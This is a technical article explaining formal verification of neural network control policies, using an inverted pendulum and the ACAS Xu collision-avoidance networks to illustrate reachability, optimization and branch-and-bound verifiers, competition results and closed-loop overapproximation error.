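# Formal verification of neural network control policies over sets of inputs

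## Neural networks as controllers, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a neural network controller means proving, by calculating over a whole set of inputs at once, that the controller behaves acceptably for every input in that set. Researchers have trained neural networks to drive cars and to tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. They usually check such a network by running it on many example situations, whereas a proof also covers the situations in the set that nobody ran. The subject draws on two older fields: formal methods, in which computer scientists prove properties of circuits and programs, and control theory, which studies how machines respond to feedback.

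The account that follows relies mainly on two works. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) surveyed the methods for proving properties of a single network and implemented teaching versions of them in one software library. The survey appeared in *Foundations and Trends in Optimization* in 2021. In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) presented an algorithm that proves properties of a network together with the machine it controls. The article appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022.

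### A pendulum held up by a motor

The running example in OVERT is an inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at its upper end, standing on a pivot that a motor can turn. Without the motor, the rod falls over. The pendulum's state at any moment is x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the angle between the rod and the vertical and x₂ is the angular velocity.

At each time step a controller reads the state and chooses a torque u for the motor. The plant is the mathematical model of the thing under control. It gives the next state from the current state and the control input, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). For the pendulum it consists of two equations:

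x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + Δτ · x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + Δτ · ( (g/ℓ) · sin x₁(t) + u(t)/(mℓ²) )

m is the mass, ℓ the length of the rod, g the strength of gravity and Δτ the length of a step. In the second equation, the sine term is the effect of gravity, which pushes a leaning rod further over, and the term with u is the effect of the motor. Sidrane and colleagues set m and ℓ to 0.5, g to 1 and Δτ to 0.1, so the new velocity is x₂ + 0.2 sin x₁ + 0.8u.

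The control policy π maps the state to the control input, u = π(x). Here it is a neural network that the researchers trained to copy a standard controller from control theory. The smaller of their two pendulum networks takes in the two state variables, passes them through two layers of 25 units each, and outputs one torque. Each unit in those layers forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. That last operation, max(0, x), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that the network divides the plane of states into regions and applies a linear formula in each.

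Connecting the plant and the policy gives a closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). The torque changes the state, and the new state changes the next torque. When the policy is a neural network, the loop is called a neural feedback system.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An open-loop guarantee concerns the network alone. It has the form

for all x in X, π(x) lies in Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. For the pendulum, X might contain every state in which the rod leans between 1 and 1.2 radians to the right, and Y every torque that pushes to the left. Liu and colleagues confine their survey to statements of this form and leave closed loops outside its scope.

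A controller whose individual outputs are good can still behave badly, though. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed its advice as a very large lookup table, which researchers then compressed by a factor of 1000 into a set of small neural networks. One much-studied property of these networks is that they command a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that proving such properties does not prove that the aircraft avoids a collision, because the aircraft may turn too slowly or the networks may change their advice a second later.

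A closed-loop guarantee therefore concerns the states that the plant and policy produce together over time. It is defined for a set I of initial states and a horizon of T steps, and it has two basic forms. An avoid property holds if every trajectory that starts in I stays out of an unsafe set A at every step up to T. A reach property holds if every such trajectory enters a goal set G within T steps. A reach-avoid property combines both requirements.

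Many methods verify these statements using the reachable set, the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time when it starts anywhere in I. Let R(0) = I, and let R(t+1) be the set of states f(x, π(x)) for all x in R(t). The avoid property holds exactly when none of R(0), …, R(T) overlaps A. The reach property holds if some R(t) lies inside G, but this condition is not necessary, since trajectories from different starting states may reach G at different steps. A method can also work backwards from the unsafe set, computing all the states that lead into it.

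The initial set in the OVERT benchmark is a small box of states with an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and a velocity between 0 and 0.2. The property requires the angle to stay at or above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, so if the rod swings back through the vertical in that time, it may lean no more than about 12 degrees to the other side.

### Why a million simulations are not a proof

Suppose an engineer draws a million starting states at random from that box, simulates 25 steps from each, and sees no violation. The box contains infinitely many states. A computer that stores each number in 32 bits can represent about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ of them, and the engineer has tried fewer than one in a billion of those. Testing an open-loop statement has the same problem, because running the network on a million inputs leaves the rest of X unexamined.

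The simulations do support a weaker, statistical conclusion. A million independent successes give 95 percent confidence that a randomly drawn start fails with probability below about three in a million. But this bounds only the average failure rate under one way of drawing starting states, and a test of this size would miss a failure region that fills a hundred-millionth of the box 99 times out of 100.

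Bak and Tran tested how often random simulation exposes failures in the ACAS Xu networks. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the same networks. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained on average 17.07 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and closed the gap as they flew, the average was 0.07, or seven near mid-air collisions in 150 million simulations. At least 93 of those hundred batches therefore contained no failures, and anyone who ran only one of them would not have discovered that the system can fail.

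The verification method works backwards from collision states. Applied to the full range of operating conditions, it usually found failures in under a minute on a large server. It also found failures that sampling missed. In the encounters with changing altitude, no simulated failure involved an aircraft under the networks' control flying faster than 343 feet per second, but verification found a failure at 964. These results assume favorable conditions (perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight), so the collisions came from the networks themselves and not from noise. The networks were an early prototype, so the results do not establish whether any system in service is safe.

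Refuting a guarantee is much easier than establishing one. Both kinds of guarantee are "for all" statements, so a single starting state from which the loop enters A disproves the closed-loop guarantee, and anyone can check this by running the simulation once. Searching for such a state without attempting a proof is called falsification. It needs fewer assumptions than verification and can handle larger systems, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that failing to find such a state does not guarantee correctness.

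### Proof by overapproximation

A verifier cannot check infinitely many states one at a time, and the exact reachable set of a nonlinear loop is usually too complicated to compute. Most methods therefore use an overapproximation, a larger and simpler set or relation that contains every true behavior. If the larger set does not intersect A, neither does the true reachable set, so the proof also holds for the original model. Sidrane and colleagues contrast this with replacing the plant by a model fitted to data, which may be close to the original on average but can omit some true behaviors. If it does, a proof about the fitted model does not carry over to the original.

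Bounding each part of the system separately can give a wider range than the true one, as one step of the pendulum shows. Suppose for illustration that the policy is u = −0.4 − x₂, which pushes back harder the faster the rod is falling. From the initial box, the true velocity after one step lies between −0.152 and −0.094, so the rod is always swinging back toward the vertical. With separate bounds, the old velocity lies between 0 and 0.2, gravity adds between 0.168 and 0.187, and the torque, which is between −0.6 and −0.4, contributes between −0.48 and −0.32. Adding the lowest values and then the highest gives a range from −0.312 to 0.067.

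That range contains every true velocity, as it must, but it also contains positive ones because the calculation does not track the connection between a high velocity and a strong push. It therefore combines the fastest fall with the weakest torque. A verifier using this range could not prove that the rod swings back. A velocity of 0.05 would look like a violation even though no starting state in the box produces it. A violation that exists in the overapproximation but not in the original model is called a spurious counterexample. The overapproximation error can accumulate over many steps, and much of the research on closed loops aims to limit it.

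A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every question in its class, without ever answering "unknown" or reporting a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always answered "unknown" would meet it. All the methods that Liu and colleagues cover are sound and always terminate, but some give up completeness for speed. Completeness is impossible for closed loops in general. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that continuous states and switching behavior can each make the reachability problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance.

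### What a verifier's answer allows one to conclude

A run of a verifier can end in four ways.

| Answer | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|
| Proved | If the verifier is sound, no state in the input set violates the property in the model. |
| Refuted | The property is false, provided the answer includes a counterexample that holds up when one runs the original model. |
| Undecided | Nothing about the policy. The approximation was too loose, and a tighter one might settle the question either way. |
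| Out of time | Nothing about the policy. More time, a faster method or a smaller input set might bring an answer. |

The proviso in the second row matters in practice because some of the solvers in the survey return "violated" as soon as their overapproximation extends outside Y. Liu and colleagues warn that the property may still hold in such cases. Without a concrete input to run through the network, a "violated" answer is no more informative than "undecided".

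The rules of the yearly competition for verification tools reflect this distinction. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, an undecided run, crash or timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organizers seldom know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must support its claim with a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it. A claim of proof has no equally simple check, so the user depends on the soundness of the method and of the program that implements it.

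A correct proof holds only for a particular model, set, property and horizon. The choice of model can change the results. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2025), a report on a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools, notes that one tool, immrax, used a different abstraction of the problems from the other tools and got different results on two benchmarks, one of them a single pendulum. A proof for the OVERT benchmark does not cover a rod that starts at 0.9 radians or what happens at step 26. The property also sets only a lower bound on the angle, so a motor that never switched on would satisfy it, because the rod would fall in the direction that increases its angle.

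## Verifying a single network over a set of inputs

Before 2017, dedicated neural network verification tools could handle little more than a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented an algorithm that proved properties of research networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every method since grows exponentially in the worst case.

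### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU has two states, active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If the state of every ReLU in a network is known, the network reduces to a linear function, and a linear program (an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear) can quickly find its largest output. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

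A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the various methods deal with this:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = a − b, for x in [−1, 1]

When x is negative, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 0.5, only a is active and y = x. When x is above 0.5, both are active and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The output therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so its exact range is [0, 0.5]. Suppose the property to verify is y ≤ 0.6. Listing the three pieces is enough to prove it here, but a verifier has to prove such properties for networks with far too many pieces to list.

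Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network. In verification, the output constraints describe a violation, such as y > 0.6. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check, and if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. The first condition holds because one can check a proposed input by running the network on it. For the second, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether each variable can be assigned true or false so that every clause on a list holds, where each clause has a form like "p or q or not r".

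The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and turns "not r" into 1 − r. For a clause with three terms p, q and r, the network calculates

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the sum of these values equals n exactly when every clause holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

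The inputs are real numbers, so the translation must still exclude values such as 0.5 that are neither true nor false. Between 0 and 1, the example network outputs zero only at the two ends, so attaching a copy of it to each input and requiring y = 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues instead add ReLU(ε − x) and ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε and require the sum to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint does not exclude 0.5, because the sum is zero in the middle of the range, but the theorem holds if the example network replaces it.

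The theorem is about the worst case. It means that very probably no complete method is fast on every network, but it doesn't establish how hard a particular network is to verify.

### The tests on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which approximate a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes in less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs, and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per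 second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Under the property mentioned earlier, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The input set X for this property is a box. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and pointed almost exactly at the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The acceptable set Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks the researchers tested, taking 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network.

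The researchers tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all of them, for a total of 171 property-network pairs. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. Deciding the other 166 took about ten days of computing. Among the properties it proved on more than one network, the hardest concerned a distant, much slower intruder and took 110 hours for 41 networks.

Of the 36 refutations, 35 concern one property, that "clear of conflict" never receives the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The researchers judged these violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The remaining refutation revealed an actual error in one network, which could output something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left".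 This disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The size of the input set affected the proof time as much as the network did. In another test, Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary input points and checked whether the advisory stays the same when every input changes by at most δ. At one of these points, with the same network, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1. A larger input set leaves more ReLUs that could be in either of their two states, so there are more cases to consider.

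### One problem statement for many methods

Many other verifiers appeared around the same time, from research communities with different vocabularies. The survey by Liu and colleagues puts them into a single mathematical form. A network is a chain of layers

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the input x, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants and σᵢ is the activation function. The last layer gives the output y = f(x), and the verification problem is the open-loop statement from the previous section, with f in place of π.

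The survey takes X to be a polytope, a flat-sided set defined by linear inequalities. Y can be a polytope or everything outside one. The collision avoidance property above is of the second kind, since the outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score form a polytope and Y is the rest. Curved sets can be handled too, because a finite collection of polytopes can approximate any bounded set to the desired accuracy.

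Liu and colleagues sort the methods by their approach to this problem. Reachability methods calculate the set of possible outputs layer by layer and check whether it lies in Y. Optimization methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for the worst output the constraints allow. Search methods divide the problem into cases and settle each one with reachability or optimization. Reluplex, for example, combines search with optimization.

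All the methods are sound. The complete ones are those that represent each ReLU exactly or can refine their approximation until no undecided cases remain.

| Family | Complete for ReLU networks | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach | MaxSens, Ai2 |
| Optimization | NSVerify, MIPVerify | Duality, ConvDual |
| Search | Reluplex, Marabou, nnenum | Fast-Lin, and CROWN when used without splitting |

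The survey also compares its own implementations on a common set of benchmark problems. The implementations are short Julia programs written for teaching, and some behave differently from the originals. For instance, the original version of the DLV method is complete, but the survey's version is not. The comparison therefore helps readers understand the algorithms, but it is weak evidence about which tool an engineer should use. The yearly competition is better evidence because the developers enter and configure their own tools.

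### Reachability: passing a set through the layers

The simplest reachability method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so a = ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The input to b, 2x − 1, lies in [−3, 1], so b also lies in [0, 1]. Since y = a − b, its lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1 and its upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1.

This is far wider than the true range of [0, 0.5]. An output of 1 would need both a = 1 and b = 0, but a = 1 only at x = 1, and b = 0 only when x is at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both units depend on the same x.

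Several reachability methods keep track of this dependence with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a linear expression in a few shared variables, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. For a ReLU that may be active or inactive, the method encloses the graph of the function in a slanted band and uses a new variable for the position inside the band:

1. ReLU(x) always lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, with e₁ in [−1, 1].
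2. ReLU(2x − 1) always lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.5, so b = 0.5x + 0.125 + 0.375e₂, with e₂ in [−1, 1].
3. Subtracting gives y = 0.125 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂. The two terms in x have cancelled.

This expression ranges from −0.5 to 0.75. Compared with the interval result, the lower bound is 0.5 closer to the true minimum and the upper bound is 0.25 closer to the true maximum, but the new bounds still do not prove y ≤ 0.6.

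ExactReach avoids the error by cutting a set in two whenever a ReLU is active for some of its inputs and inactive for others, then propagating each part separately. In the example, this yields the three pieces listed earlier and the exact range. However, the number of pieces can double with every ReLU, so exact propagation becomes impractical for large networks unless the input set is small.

### Optimization: looking for the worst output

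An optimization method would check the same property by maximizing y over all x in [−1, 1]. The property holds if the maximum is at most 0.6. The ReLU makes this maximization difficult because it is not a linear constraint.

One remedy is to replace each ReLU by the smallest set with straight sides and no dents that contains its graph. Suppose that v = ReLU(z) and that z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The replacement consists of three linear constraints:

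v ≥ 0

v ≥ z

v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

They enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so this is called the triangle relaxation. The two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the upper side is the line joining its end points.

For a, the bounds are l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper side is a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b, the bounds are l = −3 and u = 1, which also give b ≤ (x + 1)/2. To find the maximum, the linear program makes a as large and b as small as the triangles allow. The maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5, where a can be 0.75 and b can be 0. The minimum is −0.5, at x = 0. The triangle relaxation is in general at least as tight as the zonotope, and here both give [−0.5, 0.75].

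The point x = 0.5, y = 0.75 is a spurious counterexample. The network actually outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, which satisfies the property. The linear program cannot exclude this point because the triangles contain it.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents the ReLU exactly. It adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and stands for the state of the ReLU:

v ≥ 0

v ≥ z

v ≤ uδ

v ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

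If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes v ≤ z. Together with v ≥ z, this forces v = z, so the ReLU is active. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes v ≤ 0, which forces v = 0, so the ReLU is inactive.

The example needs one such variable for each ReLU. When both variables are 0, x is at most 0 and y = 0. When only a is active, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and the maximum of y is 0.5. When both are active, x is at least 0.5 and the maximum of y is again 0.5. b cannot be active while a is inactive, since x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The overall maximum is therefore 0.5, which proves the property. A solver normally avoids trying every combination by first letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four constraints back into the triangle, and then fixing individual values only where necessary.

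This explains why the bounds l and u matter. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial solver for such programs, on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks. Their Gurobi encoding used one very large constant M in place of individual bounds. With M = 1,000, that encoding would initially allow a to be as large as 500.5 in the example, so the first bound on y would be useless. Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each and failed to solve the other five within four hours, whereas Reluplex solved each of the eight in 93 seconds or less. The comparison shows an advantage over that particular encoding, not over integer programming in general, which current tools still use for small networks after computing tight bounds by other means.

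### Search: dividing the problem into cases

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. It stores the input and the output of every ReLU as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. To prove y ≤ 0.6, it looks for a point with y of at least 0.6 and tries to repair whatever is wrong with it. In outline, a run on the example could go as follows:

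1. Starting from x = 0, the algorithm raises y to 0.6 by setting a = 0.6. Now a disagrees with ReLU(x), which is still 0.
2. It repairs a by moving x to 0.6. The input to b is now 0.2, but b is still 0.
3. It repairs b by setting it to 0.2. To keep y at 0.6 it has to raise a to 0.8, which disagrees with x again.
4. It moves x to 0.8, which requires b = 0.6 and therefore a = 1.2. But a cannot exceed 1.

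Each repair undoes another one. After repairing the same ReLU a set number of times, which Katz and colleagues chose to be five after some experiments, the algorithm splits on that ReLU and treats its two states as separate cases. If a is inactive, then a = 0 and y cannot be positive. If a is active, then y = x − b, and splitting on b gives either y = x with x ≤ 0.5 or y = 1 − x with x ≥ 0.5. All three cases contradict y ≥ 0.6, so no violation exists.

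Splitting only when repairs fail can save a great deal of work. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Reluplex averaged no more than 69 nested splits for any property. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. The four general-purpose logic solvers that Katz and colleagues tried lack these techniques and did much worse on the eight simple queries, with two solving none of them.

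Another search method, branch-and-bound, calculates a bound for the whole problem and splits the problem only if the bound is too loose to decide it. The example needs one split, on the sign of x.

In the half where x lies in [−1, 0], a = 0. The input to b lies in [−3, −1], so b = 0 and y = 0. In the half where x lies in [0, 1], a is always active, so a = x. The input to b now lies in [−1, 1] instead of [−3, 1], and the upper side of its triangle drops from (x + 1)/2 to x. Since b is at most x, y = x − b cannot be negative. Since b is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1, y cannot exceed 0.5. Together, the two halves give [0, 0.5], which is the exact range.

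Triangles can therefore prove the property y ≤ 0.6 only after the split. The split removes a's triangle and shrinks b's, and those triangles were the only source of the excess. In the half with positive x, the relaxation still contains input-output pairs that the network never produces, such as x = 0.5 with y = 0, but they no longer affect the largest and smallest outputs.

The choice of split affects how many cases the verifier must check. If the verifier had cut the range of x at −0.5 instead of 0, both ReLUs would still be undecided in the right-hand part. The upper side of a's triangle would be (x + 0.5)/1.5, the bound on y would fall only to 0.67, and the verifier would have to split again. With thousands of ReLUs, a poor series of splits can produce many times more cases than a good one.

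A verifier can split either the input set or the states of individual ReLUs. Splitting the input set works well when the network has only a few inputs, such as a controller's state variables. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range hardly changes anything, so tools usually split on ReLUs.

### Linear bound propagation on graphics processors

Branch-and-bound with triangles solves a linear program for each case, and a difficult problem can have millions of cases. Linear program solvers also make poor use of graphics processors, which are fast at doing the same simple calculation many times in parallel. The tools that now outperform most of the surveyed ones use a bound that takes less computation.

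*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains to control engineers how a verifier can bound the output of a whole network between two linear functions of its inputs. If the lower function lies below the output everywhere in a box of inputs, the verifier can find that function's minimum over the box without optimization. It takes the lower end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for each input with a negative coefficient. If the minimum is high enough, the property holds throughout the box. Upper bounds work the same way with the ends exchanged.

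To obtain the linear function, a method called CROWN starts at the output and works back towards the input, replacing every undecided ReLU by one line on the side that it needs. For an upper bound on y = a − b, it needs a line above a and a line below b. The line above a is the upper side of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. Below b, any line α(2x − 1) with α between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both gives

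y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

CROWN chooses α by a fixed rule, which gives α = 0 here because the input to b is negative over most of its range. The bound becomes y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1 and is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic.

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts α step by step, following the gradient of the bound. In the example, the best value is α = 0.25, which makes the coefficient of x zero and gives y ≤ 0.75. This matches the triangle's bound without a linear program. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time and still be sound. To prove y ≤ 0.6, the verifier has to split, because even the best α only gives a bound of 0.75.

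Splitting raises a new difficulty in deep networks. The statement that a ReLU in the fourth layer is active does not correspond to a smaller box of inputs, so bounds calculated over the original box can ignore it. β-CROWN brings the statement back in as an additional term. In the half of the example where a is active, suppose that the verifier had kept the original box [−1, 1] and the original bounds on b. It would find

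y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5x − 0.5,

whose minimum is −1, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this half. Because x is at least 0 there, subtracting βx for any β of 0 or more keeps the lower bound valid. With β = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.5. The tool adjusts β by the same kind of gradient steps as α. Recalculating the bounds on b, as in the previous subsection, would raise the result further to 0.

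α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these methods with branch-and-bound. According to Li and colleagues, it can process tens of thousands of subdomains simultaneously on one graphics processor. Each bound may be looser than the one from a linear program, but the tool can compute so many of them that it usually comes out ahead. It also handles functions other than ReLU, including sines and products, which matters when a plant joins the network. MATLAB, a commercial program that many control engineers use, has offered an interface to the tool since its first release of 2026, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to apply it to the aircraft networks.

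In the worst case, the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, so much current research tries to reduce it. Davis (2026) studied lookahead, in which a verifier tries candidate splits and examines their effect before committing to one. Lookahead produced consistent speedups in both α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a verifier that combines search with optimization.

### What the tools can do now

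VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, began in 2020 and introduced standardized hardware in 2021. In the 2025 edition, seven tools completed the evaluation, on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these results for the 16 benchmarks of the main track:

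| Tool | Score (of 1,600) | Properties reported as proved | Properties refuted | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

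Each benchmark counts equally towards the score, however many properties it contains, so NNV ranks above nnenum despite deciding fewer properties. SobolBox shows why the third column should be read with caution. It samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs near its samples, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs. SobolBox accounts for 55 of the 62 wrong or unsupported answers in the table.

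Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The 2026 placings are consistent with this. In Ladner and colleagues' list of 13 tools, α,β-CROWN again came first, and the top eight all ran on machines with a graphics processor. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, finished ninth, ahead of four more complex tools.

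A newcomer, vibecheck, took second place in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the techniques described above, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programs, adjustable slopes and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. The result suggests that building a competitive verifier now takes much less labor than it used to. It is weaker evidence that the program's proofs can be trusted, because a good competition score does not prove that the code is correct.

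The organizers do test for such errors. One benchmark uses 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them known to be satisfiable and half not, which its author translated into networks much as the NP-completeness proof does. In another, every property is false, but the usual search methods have trouble finding the counterexamples, so a tool that reports "proved" probably has a bug. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

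The aircraft networks are still in the competition, and their role has changed. The benchmark consists of 186 combinations of Reluplex's ten properties with the 45 networks, and each tool has 116 seconds for each combination. In 2017, a single one could take days. The other benchmarks range over several orders of magnitude in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What the property concerns |
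|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safety condition for a controlled system, over its whole state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories in a given kind of encounter |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | An aircraft taxiing controller staying close to a linear model |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeping its label after small changes |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | An image keeping its label after changes to one or more pixels |

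The number of parameters alone gives little idea of how hard a verification problem is. The image properties in this table concern a small neighborhood of a single picture, in which most ReLUs may never change state. In one benchmark with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, the input set contains the images a camera captures as it moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter. A controller usually has far fewer inputs, but a useful guarantee has to cover a large part of its operating range, where many more ReLUs switch. The table therefore does not show that tools can verify a controller with 138 million parameters.

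## From the network to the control loop, 2018 to 2020

The verifiers described so far can bound a policy's output over a set of states. An obvious way to verify the whole loop is to compute this bound, put it into the plant's equations to get a set of next states, and repeat. This is sound but can fail badly even when every bound on the network is exact.

### A shrinking loop with growing bounds

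Take a plant with one state variable and a policy with two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t), starting in [−1, 1]

For any x, this policy outputs −x. Each step therefore halves the state, and after ten steps every trajectory is within 0.001 of zero.

Suppose a verifier stores the state x and the control input u as separate ranges. When x lies in [−1, 1], the exact range of u is also [−1, 1]. The verifier adds the largest state, 1, to half the largest control input, 0.5, and gets an upper bound of 1.5. The lower bound is likewise −1.5. The next step gives [−2.25, 2.25], and the range keeps growing by half at each step.

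| Step | True range | Range with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The bounds on u are already as tight as they can be, so a better network verifier would not help. The error has two sources. First, the verifier ignores how the action depends on the state. It combines x = 1 with u = 1, although the policy outputs −1 there, which makes the range three times too wide after one step. Second, the verifier treats every state in the enlarged range as reachable when it computes the next step, so the error triples again. After ten steps the range is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times too wide. Sidrane and colleagues use the term "wrapping effect" for the error that compounds when a method encloses the reachable set in an explicit shape at every step.

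With two or more state variables, wrapping loosens the bounds even if the verifier keeps every link within a step. For example, a plant might rotate the state by 45 degrees at each step, while the verifier encloses each result in an upright box. A square that extends 1 unit from the origin in each direction becomes a diamond, and the box around the diamond extends 1.41 units. After ten steps the box extends 32 units, although no real trajectory is ever more than 1.41 units from the origin.

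Restoring the link takes very little in the one-variable example. The verifier only has to keep x as a symbol until it has worked out the next state. Over [−1, 1], the linear bounds from the previous section give ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 and ReLU(x) ≥ x, so

x(t+1) ≤ x + 0.5 · ((1 − x)/2 − x) = 0.25x + 0.25,

which is at most 0.5. The lower bound is −0.5 by symmetry. This is the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5], and repeating the calculation halves it at every step. Boxing the result between steps is harmless here, because with one variable the box and the true set are the same interval.

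The same failure occurs on realistic systems. In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) analyzed whether a nonlinear plant with two state variables, controlled by a small network, reaches a goal region after 35 control steps. When they passed only an interval for the control input to the plant, the computed sets grew uncontrollably and the analysis broke down within 25 steps. Simulations from 100 random starting states showed no such growth. A method that kept the control input as a function of the state proved that the plant reaches the goal.

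The early closed-loop methods mostly differ in how they represent that function.

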